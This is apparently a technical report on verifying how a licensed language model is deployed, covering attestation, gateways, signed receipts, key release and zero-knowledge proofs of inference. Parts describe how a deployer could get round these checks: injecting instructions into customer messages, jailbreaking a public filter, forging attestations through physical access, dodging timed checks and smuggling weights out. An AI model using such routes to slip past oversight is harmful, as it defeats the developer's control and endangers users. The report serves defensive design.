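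| Arrangement | Whose machines produce the evidence | Who relies on it | What that party can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple's chips | Apple's | The user | The server runs software that Apple has logged |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Google's | The user, through software that Apple wrote | The server runs software that Apple has approved |
| Private AI Compute | Google's | The user | The front-end server is genuine |
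| Licensed weights with key release | The bank's or its cloud company's | The developer | The server runs the approved serving software |

PCC on Google Cloud is the closest example of what Anthropic would need on Bedrock, because Apple can limit what runs on another company's machines without operating them. AWS could similarly let Anthropic check the serving software on Bedrock, so that Anthropic would no longer depend entirely on AWS's assurances about A1.

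Key release also gives the bank a reason to cooperate, since the bank can't run the model until its server passes the check. If the developer has published the weights, the bank already has a working copy and can ignore any request for attestation.

Proving something to users can even reduce what the developer can see. If the bank's customers could verify that only the bank can read their conversations, the developer could check the system prompt only from inside the protected environment, as with OpenAI's Private Inference.

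### What a valid attestation does not show

An attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is safe. The faulty setup of Kimi K2 on vLLM would have produced valid hashes. So would Anthropic's faulty token-selection code, if Anthropic had calculated the reference values from that version. The hashes also describe the programs only at the time the machine loaded them. If a malicious request later exploited a bug and took control of the server, a new attestation could still contain the same hashes.

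A basic attestation also does not cover data that arrives after startup. The bank's system prompt and temperature come with each request, so the measurements are the same whether the prompt forbids investment recommendations or requires them. To include these values, engineers would have to build them into the measured software or have that software report them.

Finally, the evidence covers only the machines that produced it. The bank could keep one attested server to send the developer valid attestations, while answering most of its customers with a different company's model on another machine. The attestations would also remain valid if the bank used another program to rewrite the attested server's answers before customers saw them.

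## Could attestation cover system prompts, sampling settings and filters?

Attestation could cover most of these if the bank sent every request through a program that the hardware had measured at startup. That program would check the system prompt, set the temperature, run the output filter and report to the developer. It could do much less about the bank's tools, whose code usually runs on other machines. Researchers have tested parts of such a design, mostly with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

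### Bringing the configuration into the evidence

One way to cover settings that would otherwise arrive after startup is to fix them in advance. Engineers write the system prompt, sampling settings and tool list into a configuration file $c$ and combine its hash with the measurement $m$ of the software:

$$m' = H(m, H(c))$$

If the bank changes the temperature in the file from 0.5 to 0.9, $m'$ no longer matches the value the developer expects. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a similar service. The service's measured software contains the expected hashes of the weights, configuration and tokenizer. A loader checks the downloaded files against these hashes before vLLM can load the model.

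A fixed file has drawbacks for the bank. Serving software such as vLLM normally lets callers set the temperature for each request, so the file sets only a default unless the software rejects other values. Every correction to the system prompt also produces a new measurement, which the developer has to approve.

A gateway, a program that every request and answer has to pass through, is more flexible. The measurement covers the gateway's code and its policy, such as a maximum temperature of 0.5, and the gateway rejects any request that breaks the policy. The bank can then reword its greeting without asking the developer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a gateway built for AI agents, which contains a public filter and handles all of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The deployer's own part of the agent, including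 the system prompt, loads afterwards and stays private.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a narrower check, which blocks an agent if its tools or the hash of its system prompt differ from the approved versions. The check runs only when a request first enters the system, so it could miss a later change. The simulation also produces no signed reports, so it doesn't show whether a distant developer could rely on the result.

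The protected software can also sign a receipt for each request, containing hashes of the request, the answer and the configuration. The receipt gives the developer evidence of which configuration the bank used, but it doesn't stop the bank from using the wrong one. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed evidence of this kind for existing APIs, to tie a particular request to a particular answer. It separates evidence about the first part of a streamed answer from evidence about the complete answer, so that clients don't assume the former covers the whole answer.

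*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) attests a chat by hashing the question, the earlier conversation, the weights, the tokenizer and the answer. The hashed items don't include the temperature, so answers sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 could have equally valid evidence. Engineers could add the sampling settings, since the system accepts new measurements as extra scripts.

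### A design for the bank's assistant

Suppose the bank licenses encrypted weights and runs them on a server with a confidential virtual machine and GPUs in confidential mode. A design that combines the gateway with receipts could work like this:

1. The developer and the bank agree on a software image that contains the serving software, the gateway, the output filter and a policy. The policy lists the hash of the weights, the precision of the weights and the KV cache, the sampling settings, the required restrictions and the permitted tools.
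2. The server starts and attests to this image. The developer's key server releases the decryption key only if the measurement matches.
3. The serving software decrypts the weights, hashes them and stops if the hash is wrong.
4. When a customer asks a question, the gateway checks the bank's system prompt against the policy, puts together the full context and sets the temperature and top-p itself.
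5. The filter checks the answer before it leaves the protected memory.
6. The software signs a receipt. It also sends the developer regular totals, for example that it handled 10,000 requests under the agreed policy and rejected 12.

For step 6, the software can sign receipts with a key that it created inside the protected memory and included in its attestation, so the hardware doesn't have to produce a new attestation for every answer. Jin and colleagues instead request a new attestation for each answer, which takes about a tenth of a second.

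On the bank's server, the filter can also look up the customer's accounts in the bank's records without showing them to the developer, which a filter on the developer's own API couldn't do.

| Assumption | What secures it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A1: tested weights and precision | Key release, and the check on the weights' hash | The approved software has a fault |
| A2: tested restrictions in the system prompt | The gateway's check on the prompt | The bank puts a contrary instruction in a message that seems to come from the customer |
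| A3: tested sampling settings | The gateway, which sets the values | The software draws tokens incorrectly |
| A4: the bank's output filter on every answer | The filter's position between the model and the way out | The filter misses a disclosure, or the bank gives it false records of who owns an account |
| A5: no code execution among the tools | The gateway's tool list and limits on what the model can send | The code behind a permitted tool does something else |

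A2's weakness is that the bank controls the app. The bank's server could add "you may recommend our funds" to a customer's question, and the gateway couldn't detect that the customer hadn't written it. To the model, this would be the same as a user trying to talk it out of its restrictions, so the developer can reduce the risk by testing how well the model resists such attempts. The server could also invent earlier turns of the conversation. To prevent that, the gateway could sign each answer and accept an earlier answer as context only if its signature is valid.

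The bank could also alter an answer after it leaves the protected memory. Jin and colleagues changed the response in 100 trials, and the user's check detected the change every time because the hash no longer matched. The bank's customers would have the same protection only if the bank, which writes their app, built this check into it.

### Tools outside the protected memory

A5 is the hardest assumption to secure. When the assistant calls "get_balance", the call goes to another of the bank's servers, and the attestation contains no measurement of that machine.

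The gateway can at least limit what the model sends. If it lets "get_balance" receive only an eight-digit account number, a malicious message can't get the model to pass a script to the tool. The gateway can also check that the account belongs to the customer who is asking. These checks cover most of the danger that A5 is meant to exclude, but a dishonest or careless bank's server could still receive a valid account number and copy the whole customer database.

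To cover that too, the bank could move the tool's code into the measured image. The developer could then inspect it, but each change to the tool would need a new approval, and each added library might contain a flaw that exposed the weights. Alternatively, the bank could run the tool on a second attested server, and the gateway would check that server's attestation before calling it. The second server would still have to get the balance from another system, probably a central banking system that can't attest to anything, so the evidence would end at the second server.

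The same problem affects the guardrail prototype. Its agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside API, and its content safety check used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, through a service called OpenRouter. Both models ran outside the protected area. The measured code fixes which services the agent calls and can check that it has reached the real ones, but Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust those services. The proof therefore shows that the gateway requested a safety judgment from OpenRouter, but not which model produced it.

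*KNOX* (2026) attests each step of an agent's run, including the model calls, the monitor's decisions and the tasks the agent delegates. It also signs a hash of the policy on permitted tools, so nobody can swap in a more permissive policy later. The bank's developer could use such a record to find a call to a forbidden tool, but the record would look ordinary if a permitted tool contained dishonest code.

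### Proving something about a hidden prompt

The bank may not want the developer to read its system prompt, which could contain internal rules or commercial plans. A gateway can check the prompt inside the protected memory without revealing it to the developer, and report only whether it passed.

The strictest check compares the prompt with an approved hash. An auditor whom both companies trust could read the prompt and sign the hash, so the developer would never see the text. However, a plain hash can give away a prompt that is easy to guess. If the developer knew everything except a fee limit with 1,000 possible values, it could hash all 1,000 versions and find the match. The bank can prevent this by hashing the prompt $P$ together with a long random number $r$ that it keeps secret:

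$$c = H(r, P)$$

The gateway could instead check that the prompt contains a required paragraph, while the rest stays secret. This is easier for the bank but proves less, because a sentence elsewhere in the prompt could cancel the paragraph. A language model inside the protected memory could look for such sentences. But Jin and colleagues warn that a deployer can jailbreak a filter whose code is public. The bank could likewise try thousands of wordings on its own copy of the checker and submit one that passed.

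It may be better to test what the prompt does. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a TEE runs an auditor's secret test on a developer's secret weights. The TEE publishes only the overall score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The bank's hidden prompt could be a third secret input. The developer would then learn how often the assistant recommended investments under the bank's own prompt, which is closer to what the developer wants to know than whether the prompt contains a particular paragraph.

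### Encrypted weights and key release

If the bank also had an unencrypted copy of the weights, it could run the assistant without the gateway, and those runs would produce no receipts. Key release prevents this, because the bank's encrypted file works only on a machine running the approved image. As long as no decrypted copy exists anywhere else, every run of the model uses the gateway and the filter, including runs the developer doesn't know about.

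Schnabl and colleagues' protocol also gives the weights only to an attested TEE, which hashes them and aborts if they don't match the audited weights. Afterwards, each user receives an attestation linking the model, audit score, prompt and answer, which the user can show to a regulator.

All of this depends on nobody stealing the weights. An attacker might do so by exploiting a bug in the serving software, bribing someone at the developer or attacking the hardware. The bank's server would still report compliant requests afterwards, so the developer couldn't discover the theft from the server's reports.

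The gateway could slow down theft of the weights through the gateway itself. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 15 GB. If the gateway let out at most 100 MB a day, which would be ample for 10,000 text answers, a program smuggling the weights out through it would need about 150 days, and longer for a larger model. The limit wouldn't affect someone who copied the weights by another route.

A released key also stays in the server's memory, so if the developer found a fault in the approved software, the bank could keep running it until the next restart. To prevent this, the software could shut down unless the developer renewed its approval every day, but an air-gapped server couldn't receive the renewal.

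The bank can no longer retrain or round the weights on its own, but the approved software could do so for it. Chantasantitam and colleagues attest such changes by recording the method used and the hashes of the old and new weights. Rounding Llama 3.1 8B to fewer bits took 813 seconds with attestation and 774 without. The developer would know how the new copy was made but would have to test it again, because in Kadadekar's experiments some 4-bit methods removed most of a small model's refusals. Those results also cast doubt on a shortcut in Schnabl and colleagues' design, which lets auditors test a rounded model instead of the original.

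### What the prototypes cost

*Laminator* (2024) introduced attested "property cards", which are verifiable statements about a model and its training. Its proof of concept used Intel SGX and, according to Chantasantitam and colleagues, handled only classifiers that ran without a GPU. Their system extends the idea to language models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100.

| Prototype | What it ran | Measured cost | Limits its designers state |
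|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits, in an AWS Nitro Enclave without a GPU | 2.2 times the price of an ordinary processor | Users must trust the hardware maker, and prompts might still extract information about the model |
| PAL\*M | Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters | 4% to 13% more time for a session of 50 questions | Excludes physical attacks and leaks through side channels such as timing |
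| Proof-of-Guardrail | An agent that called GPT-5.1, in an AWS Nitro Enclave | 25% to 38% more time, on a machine with 18.5 times the hourly price | The filter makes mistakes, and a deployer can jailbreak it |

The PAL\*M overheads depend mostly on how often the software hashes the weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, the single-question test took 43 seconds with the evidence and 15 without, because hashing took 27 seconds. In the 50-question session, the same hashing time was spread over more answers, and the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Chantasantitam and colleagues report this as 11% because they divide the extra time by the longer total. They also compare against a machine already running in confidential mode, so the figures exclude that mode's own overhead.

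The Attestable Audits prototype would be too slow for the bank. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, so a 150-token answer would take over a minute. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for an ordinary processor. The protected version costs about 48 times as much as a GPU ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). They expected the overhead to fall to about five times with a confidential GPU. Later measurements on such GPUs found losses as low as 1.5%, which suggests it could fall much further.

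Jin and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3, one of their filters, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in a dataset of toxic conversations. Almost half of the unsafe text would have passed with a valid proof that the filter had run. A4 requires the filter to run and to catch disclosures, and attestation helps only with showing that it ran.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Every design so far requires the developer to trust a chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof of inference relies on mathematics instead. The operator first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. For each answer, it then proves that

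$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $W$ the committed weights, $x$ the full prompt and $r$ the random seed for sampling. Anyone can check the proof without the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them beyond the truth of the statement.

Cryptographic proofs of inference used to take far too long to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference with zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only samples of the computation, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Another system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

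In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which proves about 110 tokens per second for the same model on one H100. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes up about 19 MB and 17 seconds to check. Preparing the model once takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. But the proofs take 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. At the lower figure, a bank that proved one request in a hundred would add 72% to its GPU time.

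FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, which the bank's system prompt and a few pages of account history could easily exceed. It covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the top token, so it doesn't fit an assistant with a temperature of 0.5. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary serving software matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token, so the bank would have to serve the whole-number version and the developer would have to test it.

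*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves how a complete answer was computed, including random sampling from an agreed seed. On one GPU, proving 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took 92.5 seconds and cost 6.4 cents. That is 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. The whole-number version of the model agreed with the original's top token at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. This leak wouldn't matter to a developer checking its own model, but the developer would have to know the bank's prompt. With the prompt and the weights, it could instead use Karvonen and colleagues' much cheaper method of rerunning a sample of answers.

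Of these systems, the one in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) comes closest to proving A2. The operator commits to its hidden system prompts and sampling rule as well as its weights, then proves that an answer followed them. Somebody would still have to confirm that the committed prompt contained the bank's restrictions. The system checks only samples of the work, and at its default settings it accepts an operator that replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song hasn't yet shown that this version of the system hides everything it should. The system doesn't cover sampling settings chosen by users, separate classifiers or the truth of tool results, so it doesn't help with A4 and does little for A5.

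For now, attestation takes far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, and it can cover the filter as well as the model. The proofs are more attractive to someone who doesn't trust the hardware and doesn't have the weights, such as a bank that wants to know which model a cloud company is running.

### Who uses this today

The systems above serve other purposes. Schnabl and colleagues wanted to give users and regulators evidence about an audited model, and Jin and colleagues wanted to give such evidence to a chatbot's users. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents Anthropic's research with Pattern Labs as a way to protect the company's model weights and its users' data. Anthropic has no current plans to use FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which cites TechCrunch.

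Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud is the closest commercial example, but Google describes attestation of the software, not of the customer's system prompt or filters. None of these systems is a case of a developer using attestation to check a deployer's whole configuration, though two companies could privately agree to do this. A deployer such as a bank would have little reason to agree unless it needed the developer's key to run the model.

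## Does attestation hold when the deployer owns the hardware?

Attestation holds against carelessness and cost-cutting, but not against a deployer willing to tamper with its own server. It depends on secret keys that originate in the chips, and Intel and AMD don't promise to protect those keys from someone with physical access to the machine. A deployer that rents a server in a cloud data centre doesn't have that access, but one that keeps the server on its own premises can work on it unobserved, with plenty of time.

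### Who can reach the machine

| Arrangement | Party the developer wants to check | Who can reach the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The bank runs a licensed model on a rented cloud server | The bank | The cloud company's staff |
| The bank uses Claude on Bedrock | AWS, for A1 | AWS's staff |
| The bank runs a licensed model in its own building | The bank | The bank's staff |

To tamper with the chips on the rented server, the bank would need an accomplice inside the cloud company. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a research design for proving where a machine is, treats the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". It assumes that tampering would damage the operator's reputation too much to be worthwhile.

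AWS has a stake in the result when Anthropic wants to check how AWS runs Claude. But AWS also has many other customers to lose, so the argument from reputation still has some force. That argument is weaker for a bank that could tamper with one server in its basement without telling anyone outside.

Physical security doesn't solve this when the deployer controls it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. A bank may guard its server room just as carefully, but the guards work for the bank. The bank's staff could also physically access a machine that Google manages on the bank's premises.

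### What the chip makers exclude

Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes 2025 research showing that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on current server chips. A developer could then receive a valid-looking statement from an unprotected machine.

Intel replied that its memory encryption isn't designed to cover such attacks. The encryption gives only "limited confidentiality protection" against physical attackers, and doesn't stop them from altering data or replaying old data. Intel says it published this limit in 2021, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the findings also applied to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but it kept its position.

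In an earlier white paper, Intel promised that TDX would protect against "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". The two statements are compatible, since "many" doesn't mean "all", but a buyer who read only the white paper might have expected more protection.

According to *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same reason for not fixing another reported problem. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that also needs physical access. AMD calls them an extra layer of defence for something outside its threat model. A developer therefore can't count on AMD to fix physical problems, though it sometimes does.

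NVIDIA's stated scope is wider. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes "basic" physical attacks in its threat model and excludes "sophisticated" ones. One of NVIDIA's goals is to stop data leaking from memory and from the connections between chips. But the GPUs' confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor, and data in the server's main memory has only the protection that Intel or AMD provides. The weakest of the three promises therefore limits how well the bank's server is protected.

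In the protected mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers, the GPUs exchange data without encryption, while Blackwell GPUs encrypt it. A developer that licenses weights to a site it doesn't control therefore has good reason to require Blackwell or later.

Newer hardware helps in some ways. Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors have a mode that detects some kinds of memory tampering, and Intel recommends it against one class of the reported attacks. But Intel's October 2025 notice covers the same two processor families, so buying one of them doesn't guarantee protection. In 2026 NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extended confidential computing to a whole rack, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises nearly the same speed at that scale as without encryption. That would help a bank run a larger model, but it wouldn't protect the model from a skilled person with access to the rack.

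### Rejecting old firmware

The most established remedy is to stop trusting machines with outdated firmware. When a chip maker fixes a flaw, it raises the security level it considers current, and a verifier can reject any machine below that level. Intel calls this TCB recovery, after the "trusted computing base", the hardware and software that the system's security depends on. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* lets whoever verifies an attestation decide which checks to make, so the developer can be stricter than the cloud company or the bank.

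This works for flaws that firmware can fix. For its December 2025 fixes, AMD lists a "platform info bit", which presumably lets a verifier tell whether a machine has the update. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* describes this kind of check as one of attestation's main uses, especially when a flaw could make a device misreport its own state.

According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, new firmware can't fix the weakness that researchers demonstrated in 2025, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware does. Raising the minimum accepted version doesn't help either, because someone who can forge the whole attestation statement can also forge the version number in it.

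### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

An ordinary attestation identifies a machine's chip and software but not its location. Flashbots, a company that runs TEE services for cryptocurrency trading, says in *Mind the Gap* that the result looks the same whether the machine is in a large cloud company's data centre or a garage. Several remedies add the location.

Google already lets a verifier check where its Intel machines are located. Each Intel processor has a unique identifier that appears in the attestation evidence. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look up that identifier in a registry, which records the machine's physical zone and when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Google also ties the customer's specific virtual machine to the signed evidence. As Flashbots notes, this works only for Google's machines. AWS signs the attestations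 of its Nitro Enclaves itself, and Azure supplies a certificate chain showing that a virtual machine runs on Azure.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes Intel's proposed format for a signed statement that a machine with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. Any operator could use the format. It is still a draft, but Intel has published open-source tools to create and check the statements. Intel doesn't sign them, so the developer must decide whose signatures to trust.

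By default the tool makes each statement valid for five years, and the format has no way to cancel a single statement. If a hosting company sells a server after two years and forgets to reset it, the buyer could present it as the hosting company's machine for three more years. A factory reset would prevent this by giving the server a new identifier that doesn't match the old statement. An operator can also choose a shorter validity period or revoke the certificate behind a whole batch. These measures all depend on the operator keeping its records in order.

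*Proof of Cloud* describes a design called Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines the processor's attestation with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a separate security chip or a virtual version of one. The verifier checks that both come from the same machine. On servers that a customer rents whole, the verifier can also check the software that launches the virtual machine, which an ownership statement doesn't cover. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud, but not all cloud companies offer the TPM access that the design needs.

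An ownership statement for the bank's own server would tell the developer only that the machine belongs to the bank, which the developer already knew and was worried about. The statement would be useful if the bank moved the server to a hosting company's building and the hosting company vouched for it. The bank could still own the server but would no longer have unsupervised physical access to it. A bank that bought hardware to keep its data in its own building might not accept this.

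### Seals and visits

The developer could instead send an inspector. An alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, already has witnesses check machines in person on a small scale and plans to list the machines in a public registry. In December 2025, zkVerify (2025), a participant, described a session with prepared scripts, random challenges and shared records for cross-checking. The alliance's sixth machine was due a few weeks later. Someone has to check each processor separately, so the method doesn't scale easily. A more automated level of checking and one with continuous monitoring exist only in the alliance's specification.

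Tamper-evident seals would make an inspection more informative, because they would show whether anyone had opened the server since the last visit. Phala, which sells TEE hosting, cites tamper-evident hardware, video surveillance and biometric access to support its claim that there is "no feasible path" for a physical attack on its systems. This is Phala's assessment of its own security, and it mainly concerns attacks by outsiders, not by an insider such as a bank that put seals on its own server.

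Seals also reveal tampering only when someone inspects them. If an inspector comes every three months and someone opens the server the day after a visit, the developer finds out three months later. By then the bank could have copied the decrypted weights, and no inspection would get them back.

A more direct remedy would be a chip that protects its secrets even from its owner. One research programme is developing a signing chip that never stores its key. The chip instead regenerates the key from tiny physical variations in the silicon, and probing the chip tends to destroy the key. The signing chip alone should take four years, and the complete processor still needs a feasibility study.

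| Remedy | Status in late 2026 | What it does for a server in the bank's building |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting old firmware | In use | Deals with known firmware flaws, but not with hardware tampering |
| Cloud companies' own location evidence | In use at Google, AWS and Azure | Nothing |
| Intel's ownership statements | Draft format with published tools | Little, unless a third party holds the machine |
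| Linking the attestation to a TPM | Prototype | Little, unless a third party holds the machine |
| Inspection in person | In use for a few machines | Helps if the bank lets inspectors in |
| Tamper-evident seals | Hosting companies advertise them | Help only between one inspection and the next |
| Chips that resist their owners | Research | Would help most |

### How long an attestation stays informative

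A nonce proves the signed statement is new, but the measurements in the statement date from startup, perhaps weeks earlier. The statement can become outdated if the machine restarts with different software, if someone discovers a flaw in the approved version, or if the cloud company moves the virtual machine to another server. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that the processor's identifier changes in such a move. The verifier therefore has to learn of each move or regularly request fresh evidence.

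Regular checks catch some changes, but the bank could work around a fixed timetable. Suppose it uses published weights and has agreed to attest voluntarily. One night it runs unapproved software for $d$ hours. If the checks arrive at random, $\lambda$ times an hour on average, the chance that at least one falls in that period is

$$1-e^{-\lambda d}$$

The chance that at least one randomly timed check falls within a six-hour period is 22% if checks average one a day and 99.8% if they average one an hour. A server's failure to reply during the night would also be a warning.

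Signed receipts for each request can cover the time between checks, because the signing key is lost when the server restarts. Unapproved software loaded afterwards can't sign valid receipts, so the developer or the bank's customers could reject its answers.

Neither frequent checks nor receipts help against a bank that can forge the hardware's signature. Let $q$ be the developer's estimate that the bank can do this. An honest server passes every check, and so does a perfect forgery, so after $n$ passes the estimate is

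$$\frac{q\cdot 1^n}{q\cdot 1^n+(1-q)\cdot 1^n}=q$$

If the developer started at 2%, it should still be at 2% after a million successful attestations. To lower the figure, the developer needs other evidence, such as an inspector's finding that a seal is intact.

### Air-gapped sites and secrecy

At an air-gapped site, a courier could take a nonce in and bring the signed statement out. With monthly visits, the developer's latest evidence would be up to a month old, and news of a flaw could take as long to reach the site. The developer could leave its own verifier on the site to check the server every hour, but the deployer would have physical access to the verifier too.

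Some deployers also can't share the evidence freely. Bronk and colleagues warn that a machine's identifier can let others track it across attestations, and that an ownership statement reveals who owns it. A defence ministry might not want its supplier to learn how many servers it runs or when it replaces them. An on-site verifier could report only a pass or a failure, but the developer would have to trust a report it couldn't check.

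Inspection raises similar issues. An inspector at the bank could examine seals and serial numbers without seeing customers' data, but would still be an outsider in a room full of confidential systems. At a classified site, the developer might have to use an inspector with a security clearance, and the government could forbid that inspector from giving details.

Slower computing is a smaller obstacle. NVIDIA claims "minimal performance overheads" on Blackwell GPUs in its own tests of the Qwen 3.5 model, which fits the better independent measurements. Visiting every site would probably cost more than the lost speed, especially for a customer with one server in each of 40 branches.

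### Who has a reason to attest

A bank that uses published weights loses nothing by refusing to attest, because it doesn't need a key from the developer as a licensee does. A regulator or the bank's own customers might still ask it for evidence.

The threat of withholding the key has limits, because cutting off a large customer over one unexplained failure would be expensive for both sides. Stricter terms also make published weights more attractive. If the developer demands sealed servers and quarterly visits, the bank may choose a slightly worse model with no conditions, and the developer would then see even less.

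Suppose the bank would gain $b$ from tampering, which would cost $c$ to do. If $p$ is the chance of discovery and $L$ the loss that would follow, a bank that cares only about money tampers when

$$b > c + pL$$

If tampering would earn the bank $1 million, and discovery would cost it $50 million in fines and lost business, a 2% chance of discovery is enough to deter it, even if the tampering itself is free. A forged attestation passes every check, so that 2% chance has to come from other means of discovery, such as an inspector, a leaked copy of the weights or an employee who talks.

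The odds are worse for theft of the weights, because one dishonest customer is enough. If a developer licenses the model to 50 sites and each has an independent 1% chance of copying the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 39%. The thief could then run the model without the agreed controls, or publish the weights.

### Deterrent or false confidence?

One argument for attestation is that it guards against the ways a bank is likely to break A1. An engineer with no criminal intent might round the weights to save memory or install an unapproved version to fix a fault, and a failed attestation would stop either change. To get past it, the bank would have to attack its own hardware deliberately. Several employees would probably know, and the bank could hardly claim afterwards that it was an oversight.

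Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, defends the technology in a similar way. In remarks quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, she says that trying to remove the host from the circle of trust is a bad idea. She values the technology for making forced disclosure of customers' data "technically too expensive". She adds that a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business if it stole from its customers. A bank also has a reputation to protect, but fewer people would know what happened in its server room.

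Critics say the technology fails in the situation it was sold for, when an attacker has physical access to the hardware. Chip makers excuse the 2025 findings because the attacks need that access, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A successful forgery also leaves no trace in the evidence, so a developer that saw every check pass could feel safer than one that had no attestation and therefore asked more questions.

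The projects that faced this problem in 2025 seem to have agreed with the critics about untrusted operators. According to the Ritual employee's essay, every blockchain network that published a response either already had other controls on who could run a server or added some. None said it would stay open to anyone with a valid attestation. The networks kept using the technology but stopped treating it as a reason to trust unknown operators.

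Attestation also makes the developer dependent on the chip makers. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA vouch for the signing keys, write the threat models and decide which flaws to fix. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the secret material behind each processor's keys, and that a government could order them to hand it over. If so, a developer or a foreign ministry would have to trust the chip maker's government as well as the chip maker. Apple requires evidence from two manufacturers, but that rule wouldn't help much against a bank that physically holds both manufacturers' chips.
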